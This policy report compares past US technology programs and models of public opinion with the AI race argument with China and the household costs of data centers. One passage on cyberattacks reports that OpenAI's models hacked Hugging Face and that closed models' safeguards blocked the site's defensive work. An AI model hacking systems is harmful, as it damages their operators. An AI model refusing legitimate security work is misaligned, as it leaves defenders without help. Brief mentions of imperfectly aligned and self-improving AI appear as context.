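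She blamed the subcontracts, which the program had spread over the whole country. Scientists also had reason to prefer large projects, since small ones rarely lasted and a project could become too big to stop. The government can therefore keep an expensive plant going too long, as it did with breeder reactors. It also commonly abandoned useful research too early. Cohen said that motives such as prestige and energy independence "tend to wax and wane", which suits long-term research poorly, and that funding for alternative energy collapsed when oil got cheaper.

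These verdicts rest on economic costs and benefits. Cohen accepted that national prestige in space was worth something to her as a citizen, even though she would never have paid a private company for it. A program can therefore fail her test and still have been worthwhile for security. The test is fairest for programs like the SST, whose backers promised it would make money.

### Eight programs side by side

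The table counts years from each program's launch.

| Program and launch | Peak funding | First binding cut | End | Visible household cost? | Main causes of the cut or the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil import quotas, 1959 | No budget | 14 | 14 | No | Oil shortages at home |
| Apollo, 1961 | 4 | 6 | 11 | Only through the war tax | Vietnam budget, then success |
| Supersonic transport, 1963 | About 4 | 8 | 8 | The noise, not the money | Noise, poor economics, tight budget |
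| Clinch River, 1971 | Unclear | 6 | 12 | No | Fear of nuclear weapons spreading, then cost and plentiful uranium |
| Synthetic fuels, 1980 | At launch | 4 | 6 | No | Cheaper oil, scandal, the deficit |
| Missile defense, 1983 | Probably still to come | 10 at most | Still running | No | Soviet collapse |
| Corn ethanol mandate, 2005 | 12 | 10 | Still running | No | Limits of the fuel market |
| CHIPS Act, 2022 | At launch | 3 | Still running | No | Legal dispute over a research center |

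The programs that never needed yearly funding went longest without a cut. The oil quotas went 14 years and the ethanol mandate ten, compared with six for Apollo and four for synthetic fuels. Congress voted on money for Apollo and the SST nearly every year, so opponents had regular chances to cut it. Opponents of the quotas had to persuade a president to act when doing nothing was easier. The CHIPS Act also avoids yearly votes, but it is too recent to provide much evidence.

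**Visible cost** to the public explains less than one might expect, because so few of the eight programs had one. Only the SST threatened people with something they would notice every day, and it is the only one Congress ended while its rivals were still competing and its backers were still warning about them. But *The Supersonic Transport* concludes that Congress withdrew its support mainly because the budget was tight and other needs came first. The warnings had also become less convincing, since government reviewers in 1969 doubted that Concorde would be viable.

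The size of the cost seems to matter much less. The oil import quotas cost an average household about five times as much in 1969 as the SST did over eight years, and they stayed in place after a Cabinet report recommended replacing them.

**A fading threat** did more to end programs. Three of the five that have ended did so after the threat had faded, since Americans had won the race to the moon, oil had become cheaper and uranium had turned out to be plentiful. Missile defense was also scaled back after the Cold War. But Nixon ended the oil quotas while the threat from foreign oil was growing, and the ethanol mandate survived a large decline in that threat. Whether a threat has faded is also partly a matter of judgment, and officials who already dislike a program's cost will be quicker to decide that it has.

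Concentrated beneficiaries seem to affect how long a program lasts more than whether it ends. They probably kept Clinch River going for years after the case for it had collapsed, and they are the best explanation for the ethanol mandate. They couldn't save the SST, even though canceling it led to 7,500 layoffs, according to HistoryLink. By May 1971 Nixon was openly defending the plane as a source of work, praising the House for acting on behalf of "thousands of workers across the country" (*Statement About House Approval of Funds for the Supersonic Transport Program*, American Presidency Project).

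Eight cases are too few to separate these causes reliably. Programs that depend on a hidden cost also tend to have organized beneficiaries, because the beneficiaries helped choose how people would pay. Another reader could fairly give more weight to Clinch River's cost overruns, or say that Apollo ended simply because it had finished its job, not because the threat had faded.

### The programs that nobody counts

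A larger problem with drawing lessons from these programs is that most of them are well known because they ended in a dispute. Programs that run for fifty years without controversy rarely become case studies of lost support.

The most obvious omission is the American nuclear arsenal, which has lasted more than eighty years. In 2025 the Congressional Budget Office projected that nuclear forces would cost $946 billion over ten years, or about $700 per household each year, far more than Americans ever paid per household for the SST or Clinch River. Another omission is GPS, which the Pentagon approved in 1973 as a military program. Drivers now use it without thinking about the taxes that pay for it.

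Programs like these are also more typical. Cohen and Noll (1995) point out in *Privatizing Public Research* that after the Second World War, more than half of the federal research budget went to defense technology. Only one of the eight programs in the table, missile defense, is a weapon, whereas a random sample of national security programs would include far more radars and submarines than airliners.

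Counting more military programs would not make every program look durable. Kennedy's government cancelled the B-70 supersonic bomber during the Cold War, and the SST appealed partly because it reassured an Air Force unhappy about losing the bomber. Many smaller weapons projects must have ended with little notice. It is also impossible to count the programs that presidents never proposed because they expected the public to reject the cost. These omissions bias the record in both directions, though the bias toward famous failures is probably larger.

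Three conclusions look weaker after this correction. The median time from launch to the first binding cut in the table is seven years, but that is not a sound basis for predicting how long the next program will last. A first cut is also a poor sign that a program is dying. In 1979, six years after GPS was approved, the Pentagon cut about 30 percent from GPS's planned budget for the next several years and reduced the number of satellites it intended to launch. Apollo and Clinch River were first cut after the same interval, but GPS is still running. Finally, the end of the Cold War led to a much smaller nuclear arsenal and a more modest missile defense but ended neither, so a fading threat may be more likely to shrink a military program than to kill it.

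The evidence on how people pay for a program is more reliable, because much of it compares parts of the same program or industry. Congress ended the ethanol tax credit but kept the mandate. American officials gave up the price floor on Japanese memory chips but kept the target for sales in Japan, which cost American buyers nothing. Neither comparison depends on how many little-noticed successes the table omits. But both come from industries with strong lobbies, so they are weak evidence about programs without one.

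The difference between commercial and military programs also holds up, and it may explain why the arsenal and GPS lasted. The SST had to sell tickets, and synthetic fuel and Clinch River had to compete economically with oil and ordinary reactors, so anyone could compare them with cheaper alternatives. The government buys nuclear weapons for itself, and no market price shows whether it is paying too much. Bugos noticed the same advantage in Apollo, which needed no economic justification because nobody expected it to make money.

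## How does public support respond to rising cost and fading threat?

Public support seems to fall mainly because people come to see the threat as smaller or the goal as out of reach, and less because the cost has passed some limit. Eight programs are too few to show this, but pollsters have asked Americans the same questions about defense budgets and wars for years, so political scientists have more data on those. Christopher Wlezien's model explains why people want less spending once they have the spending they wanted. John Mueller's model describes how support for a war falls as casualties rise. Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler argue that people tolerate the cost as long as they expect to win. Nobody designed these models for technology programs, and none of them fits Apollo well.

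### The public as a thermostat

Pollsters usually ask whether the government is spending too much, too little or about the right amount. The answer depends on how much people would like the government to spend and also on how much they think it is spending already. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, wrote this as a formula:

R = P* − P

The public's demand for more spending is the gap between the level it would prefer and the actual level. Suppose people would like to spend $100 billion on defense and the government spends $80 billion. They want $20 billion more. If Congress adds $15 billion, they want only $5 billion more, even though they are just as worried about the enemy as before. A poll that shows less demand for spending can therefore mean either that the threat has faded or that spending has already increased.

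Wlezien tested the formula on American defense spending from 1977 to 1991. He measured R by taking the percentage of people who said the country spent too little on defense and subtracting the percentage who said too much. Nobody can observe P* directly, so he used dislike of the Soviet Union as a stand-in, again subtracting one percentage from the other. He then estimated how the wish for more spending changed from each year to the next:

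change in R = 11.5 + 0.66 × (change in dislike this year) + 0.60 × (change in dislike last year) − 2.70 × (percentage growth in defense appropriations, after inflation)

A 10-point rise in dislike of the Soviet Union raised R, the measure of public support for more spending, by 6.6 points that year and another 6 points the next. Each 1 percent increase in appropriations lowered R by 2.7 points, so an increase of just under 5 percent cancelled the combined gain. A 10-point fall in dislike lowered R by the same amounts, whatever happened to the budget. The model's constant of 11.5 means that, with no change in relations, the public wanted about 4 percent more each year after inflation.

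The equation accounts for 84 percent of the variation in opinion, but it was estimated from only 15 yearly observations, all from one rivalry. The effect of appropriations barely weakened when Wlezien left out 1981 and 1982, the years when appropriations rose most.

Wlezien found that people reacted when Congress voted the money, but found no separate reaction when agencies spent it. People must have learned of the vote from the news or from others, because nothing had yet changed in their own lives. The model therefore describes when people think the country is doing enough, and has no term for what they pay. In polls like these, people can also ask for more spending without accepting a tax or a cut elsewhere, as Van Hauwaert, Wlezien and Carlin (2025) point out in *What moves (spending) mood?*.

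The source of that sense of threat is less clear. *Cold war belligerence and U.S. public opinion toward defense spending* (2003) reports that the public reacted to changes in American belligerence but not to changes in Soviet belligerence. This could be consistent with Wlezien's finding, because Wlezien measured how people felt about the Soviet Union, and those feelings may have followed what American leaders were saying. If so, a race argument could keep winning public support after a rival declined, as long as officials kept warning about the rival.

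Wlezien also found a one-way trade-off. When a greater Soviet threat raised the public's preferred level of defense spending, support for social programs fell by about a tenth as much. When people felt better about the economy, they wanted more social spending, but their preferred level of defense spending did not change. People seem to decide how much defense the country needs and then divide up what is left. A program the public sees as defense would therefore have first claim on money, while one it sees as ordinary spending could lose support when a threat appears elsewhere.

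### Most of the loss comes early

In *War, Presidents, and Public Opinion* (1973), Mueller used casualties to measure the rising burden of the wars in Korea and Vietnam. He found that support for both wars started at about the same level and fell by about 15 percentage points each time the number of Americans killed, wounded or missing grew tenfold.

The table applies that rule to an invented war that has 60 percent support when casualties reach 1,000.

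| Casualties so far | Support | Points lost per extra 1,000 casualties since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60% | – |
| 2,000 | 55.5% | 4.5 |
| 5,000 | 49.5% | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 45% | 0.9 |
| 50,000 | 34.5% | 0.3 |
| 100,000 | 30% | 0.1 |

In Mueller's model, support for the war fell with the logarithm of casualties, so a rise from 1,000 to 10,000 casualties reduced support as much as a rise from 10,000 to 100,000. He chose this form because he assumed that people notice small losses at the start of a war but only large ones later. In a 2005 *Foreign Affairs* article, he attributed the pattern to reluctant supporters leaving quickly, while those who remain are harder to put off.

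If support for technology programs followed the same curve as support for wars, they would lose the most support in the first few years, while the cost was still a small part of the final bill. A program that survived those years would have fewer but more loyal supporters, and a large overrun near the end would do little damage. The curve can't describe a recovery in support, though, because it depends on total casualties, which never go down.

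Mueller (2000) argues in *Public Opinion as a Constraint on U.S. Foreign Policy* that people weigh losses against what is at stake. In the Korean and Vietnam wars, the stakes shrank while the losses grew. Korea came to look like a distraction from Europe once it was clear that the Soviet Union would not join in. Vietnam mattered less after Indonesia turned away from communism in 1965 and China became absorbed in its Cultural Revolution. A curve that relates public support only to casualties therefore attributes the effect of the fading threat to casualties too.

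By early 2005, when about 1,500 Americans had died in combat in Iraq, about as many people called that war a mistake as had said so about Vietnam when nearly 20,000 had died. Mueller attributed this to a weaker commitment to the cause, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why Iraq war support fell so fast*. His explanation is reasonable, and it means that the 15-point figure from Korea and Vietnam can't be applied to a different cause.

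### Does the cost matter if people expect to win?

Gelpi, Feaver and Reifler studied the Iraq war and argued that people's tolerance of casualties depends mostly on whether they expect success. In their account, casualties reduce support much more when people are pessimistic than when they think the country is winning.

The casualty curve also has a statistical weakness. Total casualties only grow, so they will correlate with any decline in support over time, whatever its cause. In *War, casualties, and public opinion*, Gartner and Segura accepted that casualties affect opinion but objected to measuring them only by the running total, because recent losses matter too.

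Pollsters asked about support in only about half the months of the Korean War and a third of those in the Vietnam War. In *Fighting to win*, Sidman and Norpoth (2012) filled some of the gaps with similar questions and used a statistical method that can handle the rest. They first repeated Mueller's analysis, with deaths as the only explanatory factor, and found that support dropped about 20 points for each tenfold rise in deaths in Korea and 10 points in Vietnam. When they also accounted for the carryover of opinion from one month to the next, a change of president and one major event in each war, the effect of casualties disappeared in Korea and shrank to less than 4 points in Vietnam.

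The events mattered much more. When China entered the Korean War in late 1950, support fell by about 22 points. In Vietnam, the Tet Offensive, a wave of Communist attacks in early 1968, eventually lowered support by about 14 points. Support for the Vietnam War had been the same in November 1967 as in November 1964, despite almost three years of heavy fighting. This is the best evidence against the casualty curve, which implies that most of the loss of support should have come in those years.

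In a Gallup poll from February 1968, during the Tet Offensive, about seven in ten people who thought the United States was making progress supported the Vietnam War, compared with two in ten of those who thought it was losing ground. One poll can't show whether people's view of the war's progress shaped their support or the reverse. Sidman and Norpoth cite Berinsky and Druckman's objection that people may say a war is going badly because they dislike it. The Korean War evidence is weaker still because it comes from a question about whether President Truman or General MacArthur was right about strategy. Sidman and Norpoth treat siding with MacArthur, who wanted an all-out war, as a sign of having lost hope of victory.

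These results suggest that a surprising move by a rival can either raise or lower public support. Sputnik raised support for a space program because Americans thought they could still catch up. China's entry into the Korean War was at least as big a surprise, but it made the war look much harder to win, and support collapsed. A program's backers may therefore gain from a rival's success only while people believe the money can still change the result.

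### Apollo as a test

Between the summer of 1965 and early 1969, NASA's appropriation fell by about a quarter, but the share of Americans who wanted to cut space spending rose by 7 points and the share who wanted to increase it fell by 2. Wlezien's R, the share who want more spending minus the share who want less, therefore fell by about 9 points. Under the thermostat model, the cuts should have made people more willing to spend, unless the level they preferred was falling even faster than the budget.

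If people had reacted to NASA's budget as strongly as Wlezien estimates they reacted to the defense budget, a cut of a quarter would have raised R by more than 60 points, which is implausibly large for a program few people followed closely. His much smaller estimate for social programs, 0.18 points for each 1 percent, implies a rise of between 4 and 5 points, but R fell.

The simplest explanation is that people didn't know about the cuts. Wlezien found that his model worked less well for space exploration, and he thought the public picked up little information about it. Most people don't know NASA's budget well, according to *NASA Funding in Congress* (2020). People who want a cut and don't hear that it happened will go on wanting one. This explains why support failed to rise, but something else must have pushed it down.

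Competing needs are the most likely cause of the change in opinion. People polled in six cities in late 1965 ranked five other public issues ahead of space. Launius quotes Newsweek's judgment a year later that Vietnam and the condition of the poor and the cities made space flight look like "an embarrassing national self-indulgence". We would expect this from Wlezien's trade-off if people thought of NASA as ordinary spending, because the war would then have had the first claim on their money. Launius also thinks that the crisis behind the original decision was fleeting, so a fading threat may have contributed. It can't have contributed much, because most people had cared little about beating the Russians. The change in opinion was fairly small, and the 2-point drop in the share wanting more spending is within a poll's normal error.

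If we count dollars instead of casualties, Mueller's curve roughly matches the change in opinion on NASA after 1965, but this is probably luck, because the curve fails for the years before. NASA had received about $16 billion from fiscal 1962 to the summer of 1965 and about $33 billion by early 1969. By Mueller's rule, that doubling should have lowered support by between 4 and 5 points, and the share wanting cuts rose by 7. But the total had grown almost ninefold between fiscal 1962 and fiscal 1965, which should have lowered support by 14 points. Instead, the decade's only poll majority for paying for a moon trip came in October 1965.

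Expecting success did not raise support much either. In December 1968 three astronauts flew around the moon on Apollo 8, which made a landing look much more likely. Yet the early 1969 poll found more people wanting cuts than in 1965. Even the landing won Apollo majority support only briefly. Mueller found something similar for wars, where success brought presidents little or no lasting political gain. Confidence may help people accept the cost of something they care about, but most Americans did not care very much about the moon.

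More recent polling also shows stronger support for the race than for paying for it. Global Strategy Group's *The Next Frontier* (June 2026) reported that voters thought by a wide margin that the United States should stay at the cutting edge of space exploration, even if it meant spending more. But most were comfortable with the current budget and hesitant to raise it without a compelling reason, even though China aims to land a crew on the moon by 2030.

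The thermostat model seems to fit somewhat better over a longer period. The Space Review's *Having their Moon Pies and eating them, too* compared NASA's budget with an index of public willingness to fund space between 1973 and 2008. Willingness rose during the 1970s while NASA's share of federal spending fell, and the two had a correlation of −0.73 over the whole period, as the model would predict. But willingness had a positive correlation of 0.33 with NASA's inflation-adjusted budget, so whether the model fits depends on which budget figure people have in mind, if any.

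### From wars to technology programs

Results about wars and defense budgets may not apply to technology programs, mainly because people hear much more about wars and defense. Wlezien found that people at every level of education adjusted their views to the defense budget. With social programs, better-educated people adjusted more, and the public as a whole reacted mostly to total social spending rather than to spending on each program. A chip subsidy or a reactor is harder to follow than defense or social spending.

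The cost of a technology program is also harder to see than deaths in a war, because it is usually hidden in taxes or prices. Mueller concluded that American troops could stay in a peacekeeping mission almost indefinitely as long as nobody was killing them. Technology programs may last for the same reason, but the SST and the price floor on memory chips suggest that this protection ends when the cost becomes visible to people who can act on it. None of the models predicts how fast support would then fall, because the war studies begin with a cost that everyone could already see.

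Party loyalty may also have changed how public support responds to spending. Wlezien found no sign in data up to 1991 that people were simply reacting to which party held the White House. Van Hauwaert and colleagues, who studied social spending up to 2019, found that preferences now move against the president's party as well as against the budget. If the same is true of technology, support for a program could rise or fall after an election even if its cost and the threat stayed the same.

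Public opinion also has to influence Congress before it can cause a binding cut. It probably does for military spending. Russett, Hartley and Murray, in *The End of the Cold War, Attitude Change, and the Politics of Defense Spending*, describe changes in the Cold War military budget as largely predictable from Soviet military spending and American public preferences. But *NASA Funding in Congress* reports no clear tendency for members to vote for more space funding because the public wants it.

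These models also don't predict how long a race argument will last. In the thermostat model, support for more spending falls only when the threat shrinks or the budget grows. Mueller's curve depends on total casualties, regardless of how long they took. In the invented war above, support falls below 50 percent after about 3,600 more casualties, which would take seven months at 500 a month and six years at 50 a month. If expectations of success matter most, when support falls depends on events such as Tet, whose timing is hard to predict.

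Real wars have varied almost as much. More than half the public called the Iraq war a mistake after about 15 months, according to Gallup. Opinion on the Korean War reached that point in March 1952, less than two years after the fighting began, and opinion on the Vietnam War took more than three years.

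## What is the race argument for AI, and what has it secured?

The race argument for AI is that the technology will decide which country is richest and strongest, that China is close behind the United States, and that any delay at home would let China take the lead. People who make this argument have won controls on chip exports and faster federal permits for data centers, and they have persuaded a president to refuse when the heads of leading laboratories asked him to slow AI development. Congress has been harder to persuade. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against blocking state AI laws, although supporters had said the country needed the block to beat China.

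### What winning would mean

The Trump administration set out the official version of the race argument in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled "Winning the Race". It wrote that the country with the largest AI industry "will set global AI standards and reap broad economic and military benefits", and that the United States had to win "just like we won the space race".

*The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026), by two law professors who reject the argument, quotes several other versions of it. Vice President JD Vance warned that if Americans paused for safety they might end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, said that a country behind on AI would fall behind everywhere, including in science and education. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went furthest and told the military that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks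 of imperfect alignment". Imperfect alignment means AI that doesn't reliably do what people want.

Supporters of the race argument disagree about what winning means, so the argument can support opposite policies on chips. Many Biden officials thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any mental task a person can, might arrive soon. They worried that it might give whoever built it first a lasting advantage, so they wanted to keep advanced chips out of China. Several of Trump's advisers have doubted that AGI is near. David Sacks, the White House's former AI czar, said that winning means the world runs on American technology, which is a reason to sell chips abroad.

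### From a Chinese plan to an American campaign

In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. American fears of losing an AI race began then, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The consulting firm Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS soon compared the contest to the space race in a sponsored article in The Atlantic. Also in 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

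In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the Senate that restricting work on technologies like facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2021 a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, called for five times as much Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

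AI companies took up the race argument as the technology improved. In 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that a group of allied countries scale up AI quickly while denying rivals the key chips. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang of Scale AI bought a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the coming Action Plan and used it to support every request, including looser copyright rules. That August, backers including OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched a political fund that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that they said would help China.

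The closest thing to a shock from a rival came on January 20, 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that seemed close to the best American ones. Trump revoked Biden's order on AI safety the same day, and Sacks cited R1 as proof that Trump had been right to do so. Congress had responded to Sputnik by spending more, but the main response to R1 was calls for fewer rules.

The history published by Transformer is critical of the industry, and Transformer's main funder is a foundation that also funded some of the think tanks that shaped Biden's chip policy. Even if the history is right about the companies' motives, the companies may be right about China. Altman's 2017 warning looks like a pitch, but by 2025 Chinese laboratories were serious competitors.

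### What the argument has been used to get

| Date | Decision | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Biden restricts sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China | China can still buy some advanced chips under license |
| September 2024 | California's governor vetoes a bill requiring safety tests of powerful models | California passed a lighter law a year later |
| January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's order on AI safety reporting | States kept writing their own rules |
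| July 2025 | Trump tells agencies to speed up permits for large data centers and offer federal land | States and counties make many of the decisions |
| December 2025 | Trump signs an order against state AI laws | An order can't repeal a state law |
| September 2026 | Trump refuses to slow AI development | He began talks with China on AI incidents the same month |

The chip controls are the best evidence that the argument can change policy, because they cost American companies sales. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, called them misguided and argued that America wins by sharing its technology. The government has both loosened and tightened the controls. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Nvidia's second-tier chip, the H200, was still the most advanced China could buy, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans,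 Bessent says* (2026). The same week, the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from renting better chips in overseas data centers.

The race argument probably mattered less for the decisions that freed companies from rules, because companies wanted those decisions anyway and Trump dislikes regulation. California's bill shows how hard it is to tell how much the argument mattered. Opponents backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI", but the governor's main stated objection was that it regulated models by size rather than by how people used them.

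The race argument secured money from Congress for Apollo. Private companies pay for most of the building in AI, so there the argument has mostly secured permission to build, and opponents have to fight over permits and rules more than budgets.

### Where it failed

In May 2025 the House passed a tax and spending bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. The head of a technology trade group called the ban "important in the race against China", and advertisements made the same case. Republican governors and state attorneys general of both parties objected because the ban would have wiped out state laws, such as those on child safety and imitations of musicians' voices. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

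Opposition was somewhat weaker than the vote suggests, because even Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who had led the effort to pass the ban, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to lose. Still, the attempt failed in a Congress where both parties' leaders said they wanted to beat China. Republican leaders tried to add a similar ban to the annual defense bill that autumn and failed again.

Trump then acted alone, with a December order that threatened to withhold federal funds from states with the "most onerous and excessive laws" (Lissner 2026, *A Populist Backlash Over AI is Brewing in America*). A later president can cancel the order with a signature, so it is a much weaker gain than a law would have been. The Senate's vote took nothing away from AI companies, so it wasn't a first binding cut, but it showed that senators would not give up their states' power to regulate because of the China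 argument alone.

### When the laboratories asked to slow down

On September 12, 2026, Amodei said the industry should slow development so that safety measures could catch up. Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed. Their position was in tension with the race argument, which Amodei and Altman had both helped to spread.

Trump answered the next day that the United States was leading China and that he wanted "to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins", according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He accepted that some regulation might be needed but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces". House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted "some guardrails" and said that losing the country's edge would be a national security threat.

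The refusal shows that the race argument no longer depends on the laboratories' support. The president had adopted it as his own and used it against people who know the technology far better than he does. Those people may also have had commercial motives. A slowdown with extensive testing would favor the companies already ahead, because only a few rich ones could easily comply.

### How far behind is China?

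The gap between released models appears to be months long. Sebastian Raschka (December 2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from benchmark scores that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best downloadable Chinese model, was about three months behind the best models sold to the public. The research group Epoch AI (October 2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer gap in hacking skills. Both figures exclude stronger models that American laboratories haven't released, so their actual lead is probably longer.

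China is further behind in chips. Bessent said it was "probably many years behind" in building its own, though he was defending his government's export policy. A country with fewer good chips can still stay close by copying its rivals' models. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of training on its models' answers, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

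The size of the gap tells us which delays would matter. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay from 2025, put America's advantage in computing power at about tenfold and estimated that this was worth one to two years. It also estimated that the main safety bills of the time would raise the cost of training a model by 1 or 2 percent. If every tenfold difference in computing power is worth the same amount of time, we can convert these figures:

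- A 2 percent rise in training costs would shorten the lead by three to six days.
- Selling China advanced chips freely, which could have cut the advantage to about twofold, would shorten it by 8 to 17 months.

These numbers are rough, and the one-to-two-year lead is already out of date. But the two effects differ by a factor of nearly a hundred, so the comparison should hold even if the estimates are fairly far off. The race argument is a poor reason to reject light safety rules, but a much better one to reject a long pause that only Americans observe, because a six-month pause could erase the whole lead in released models.

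It is also unclear how hard the Chinese government is racing. Transformer points out that the government's main AI plan, AI+, doesn't mention AGI and mostly aims to spread AI through the economy. The heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, but Chinese companies have invested far less than American ones. This weakens the claim that both countries are racing toward the same goal. It matters less for the claim that falling behind would be dangerous, since China could use a strong model for military purposes whatever its planners intended.

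### A race without a finish line

Arbel and Tokson's main objection is that the race metaphor requires a finish line, and AI has none. The race to the Moon ended with the first landing. Military AI abilities accumulate steadily, and a country that gets ahead this year can fall behind the next. The only way to win permanently would be to use a temporary lead to disable the rival, through conquest or the threat of destruction. Arbel and Tokson argue that if officials mean this by winning, they should tell the public.

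They add that an advance by the leader often helps the follower. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods quiet, but the release showed that the approach worked, and DeepSeek matched o1 four months later. In stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, by contrast, the leaders have stayed ahead for decades. Those leads depend on factories and hard-won manufacturing skill, whereas AI methods spread through published papers and employees who change jobs.

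Responding to calls for a six-month pause on AI, Prasad and Welch accepted in *AI Race* that AI has no finish line but argued that the United States must compete. In an indefinite race, such as the contest between Britain and Germany to build battleships before 1914, either side could be vulnerable at any moment if it fell behind, whereas in a definite race, such as a marathon, only the order at the end counts. They worry that if China caught up but didn't expect to stay level, Xi Jinping might decide to attack Taiwan before the chance passed.

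Short leads could matter in cyberattacks as well. A company with the better model can find and repair weaknesses in its software before an attacker's model finds them, and Bessent calls an American lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. But a lead helps only if defenders can use the leading models. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Clement Delangue, who runs the site, told the United Nations Security Council that his team turned to closed American models for help, but the models' safeguards blocked the work, so the team used an open Chinese model.

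Prasad and Welch's reply gives a good reason to care about staying ahead, but it doesn't show that a bigger lead is always safer. One of their own examples is Japan, which attacked in 1941 partly because its leaders expected to become ever more dependent on the United States. If China's leaders expected to fall permanently behind in AI, they might reason the same way.

The disagreement depends mostly on whether AI will soon be able to improve itself. If it can, and each improvement speeds up the next, a three-month lead could become permanent. Arbel and Tokson doubt this will happen, because technologies usually bring diminishing returns and AI would still need more chips and electricity. If they are wrong, the argument for racing is stronger, but it is also more dangerous to build such a system before anyone knows how to control it.

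The lack of a finish line also makes it unclear how long people might have to pay. Nobody can say in what year the race with China will be over, whereas Webb could promise Kennedy that spending on Apollo would drop once NASA got "over the hump".

### Talks with the rival

In September 2026 Trump told the United Nations that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. That week Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York, and China's commerce ministry described it as the two countries' first dialogue on AI, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. Xi then made a state visit to Washington. At its end the two governments published separate statements with nearly the same two commitments, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints side by side:

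- a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November;
- a communication channel for AI incidents.

The most obvious difference is that the White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese government kept "AI", even though the White House said both sides had agreed on the new term. Officials have not made clear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Neither commitment requires anyone to build AI more slowly.

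Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi said AI must always stay under human control, but does not mention a military agreement. Voice of America (November 2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, reported that no written statement from the talks included one. Neither government has explained how the rule would work, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. So the dialogue and the incident channel are in writing, but the evidence for the military agreement is Bessent's statement.

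Talks like these could weaken the race argument. Friendlier relations may make the threat look smaller, and Wlezien found that Americans wanted less defense spending when they disliked the Soviet Union less. Talks also make it easier to imagine both countries slowing down together. People who argue against delay assume that China would carry on regardless, so each time Xi offers to cooperate on safety, Trump's critics can ask why he doesn't test the offer. Trump has avoided the question by saying that he wants to leave AI regulation "exactly where it is" and that China agrees.

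Xi may be giving up little by making these offers. Roytburg notes that they let China look like the responsible power while it asks for looser chip controls. In July 2026 China also launched its own AI cooperation organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy.

For now the talks don't conflict with the race argument, because the talks are about accidents and human control and the argument is about speed. Bessent said the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". Three days before the Shenzhen meeting his government tightened the chip rules, and around the time of an earlier summit in May a White House memo accused Chinese entities of stealing American AI on an "industrial scale". Cooperation and competition also overlapped during the Cold War. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963, and NASA's appropriations rose for two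 more years. The joint Apollo-Soyuz flight came only after the cuts to Apollo.

An agreement on the speed of AI development would need a way to catch cheating. In September, Amodei suggested to the Security Council that countries begin with something everyone could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then build systems to verify each other's promises. If those systems worked, American officials could no longer simply assume that China would keep going while the United States slowed down.

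## What does the AI build-out cost households?

In the 13 states where PJM runs the power grid, data centers probably add around $10 a month to a household's electricity bill. Nationally, their effect up to 2024 was small, and researchers disagree about whether they raised or lowered bills. Companies pay for most of the buildings and computers, so little of the cost appears in the federal budget. Households pay through electricity bills, state taxes and the prices of phones and computers, and people who live near a site also put up with noise.

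### How a data center can raise a neighbor's bill

A data center can make its neighbors' power more expensive even if it pays for all the electricity it uses. Grid operators run the cheapest power plants first and add more expensive ones as demand rises. In most wholesale markets, the last plant they need sets the price that all of them are paid, so a large new customer raises the price for everyone on the same grid, at least until someone builds more plants.

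A grid also needs enough plants for its busiest hours. PJM secures them through an auction, normally three years in advance. It forecasts peak demand, plant owners offer to be available, and PJM pays every owner whose offer it accepts the same capacity price. Electricity suppliers pay according to how much power their customers use at peak times, and they pass the cost on to those customers. Because PJM buys for forecast demand, a data center can raise the price before it is built.

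The cost of new power lines reaches bills more slowly, because regulators let utilities recover it, plus a profit, over several decades from all customers in an area. The Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis (IEEFA), a research group that favors clean energy, found that customers in West Virginia may pay $440 million for a line that supplies data centers in Virginia, Bisnow reports.

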